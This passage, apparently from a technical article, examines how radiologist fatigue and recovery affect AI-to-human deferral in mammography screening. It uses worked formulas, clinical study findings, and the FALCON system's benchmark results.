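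after working for time t: F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)

after resting for time s: F = F₀e^(−μs)

F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the period, and λ and μ are the rates of tiring and recovery. Suppose an hour of reading takes a fresh expert halfway to complete fatigue, and 20 minutes of rest halves the fatigue. Two hours of reading without a break raise F to 0.75, but a 20-minute break in the middle lowers the final value to 0.63. If complete fatigue lowers accuracy by 12 points, the expert finishes 9 points below normal without the break and 7.5 with it.

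FALCON's workload count would be the same in both cases. The difference grows over a day. If the expert alternates an hour of reading with 20 minutes of rest, the loss at the end of each hour levels off at 8 points, while a count of cases keeps rising.

These rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure them for its own readers. In English screening, recalls rose after short breaks. This resembles partial recovery, but the readers had regained their willingness to recall women, and false alarms rose too.

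### Differences between people and cases

The benchmark varies how quickly its experts tire, but no expert in its training ranges stays steady through a long run of referrals. Real readers differ in the direction their performance changes as well as the speed. When Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared four readers at one English screening centre, one radiologist seemed to recall fewer women in the afternoon than in the morning. Another recalled fewer around lunchtime and at the end of the day, and a third had no visible pattern. Four people are too few to say whether these differences are stable.

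Experience may explain some of the variation. In a time-of-day study reported in The Hospitalist, radiologists with less than five years' experience after training had odds of a false alarm that rose by 12% an hour with three-dimensional mammograms and 9% with ordinary digital ones. Among more experienced radiologists, the odds changed by less than 2% an hour. Dr Lourenco, quoted by RSNA, the North American radiology society, suggested that experienced readers may process images more automatically and with less effort.

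Averages can also hide a decline on hard cases. Suppose fatigue lowers accuracy by ten points on the hardest fifth of cases and not at all on the rest. The average decline is two points, and the formula with f = 2 gives a loss of 0.04 points. But if the hard cases are near the deferral threshold, the relevant δ is ten points and the loss is one point, 25 times as much. The small average changes in clinical studies therefore do not prove that a fixed rule is harmless. The benchmark cannot test this because its experts are equally likely to make a mistake on any image.

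### Stress tests and rare bad days

Including the benchmark's rapid decline makes sense as a stress test, because a deferral system should keep working even when an expert's accuracy collapses. Stress testing is a weaker justification for the middle setting, which Zhang and colleagues call "normal fatigue" and describe as typical of workplaces.

Rare bad days are a better argument for severe curves. Suppose an expert has their usual accuracy on 95% of days and is 20 points less accurate on the other 5%, perhaps after a night without sleep. The average decline is one point, and the loss calculated from that average would be 0.01 points if f = 2. The true average loss from ignoring the bad days is 0.2 points, twenty times as much, and all of it falls on the patients whose cases the expert reads on those days.

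However, applying a steep curve every day is the wrong remedy. If the system always assumed that the expert was 20 points less accurate, it would be right on the bad days but lose 4 points on all the others, or 3.8 points averaged over all days. It cannot tell a day after poor sleep from an ordinary one by counting the cases an expert has read. To benefit from adapting, the system would need some evidence about the expert that day.

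FALCON's own results on mistaken fatigue assumptions are more encouraging. With an expert whose accuracy stayed above 80%, it scored 79.7 after training on the usual range of tiring experts and 79.6 after training on that steady pattern. Training for fatigue that never occurred therefore did not measurably lower its score in this test. This may be because the benchmark controls how many cases the system refers, so FALCON could not simply stop using an expert whose fatigue it had wrongly predicted.
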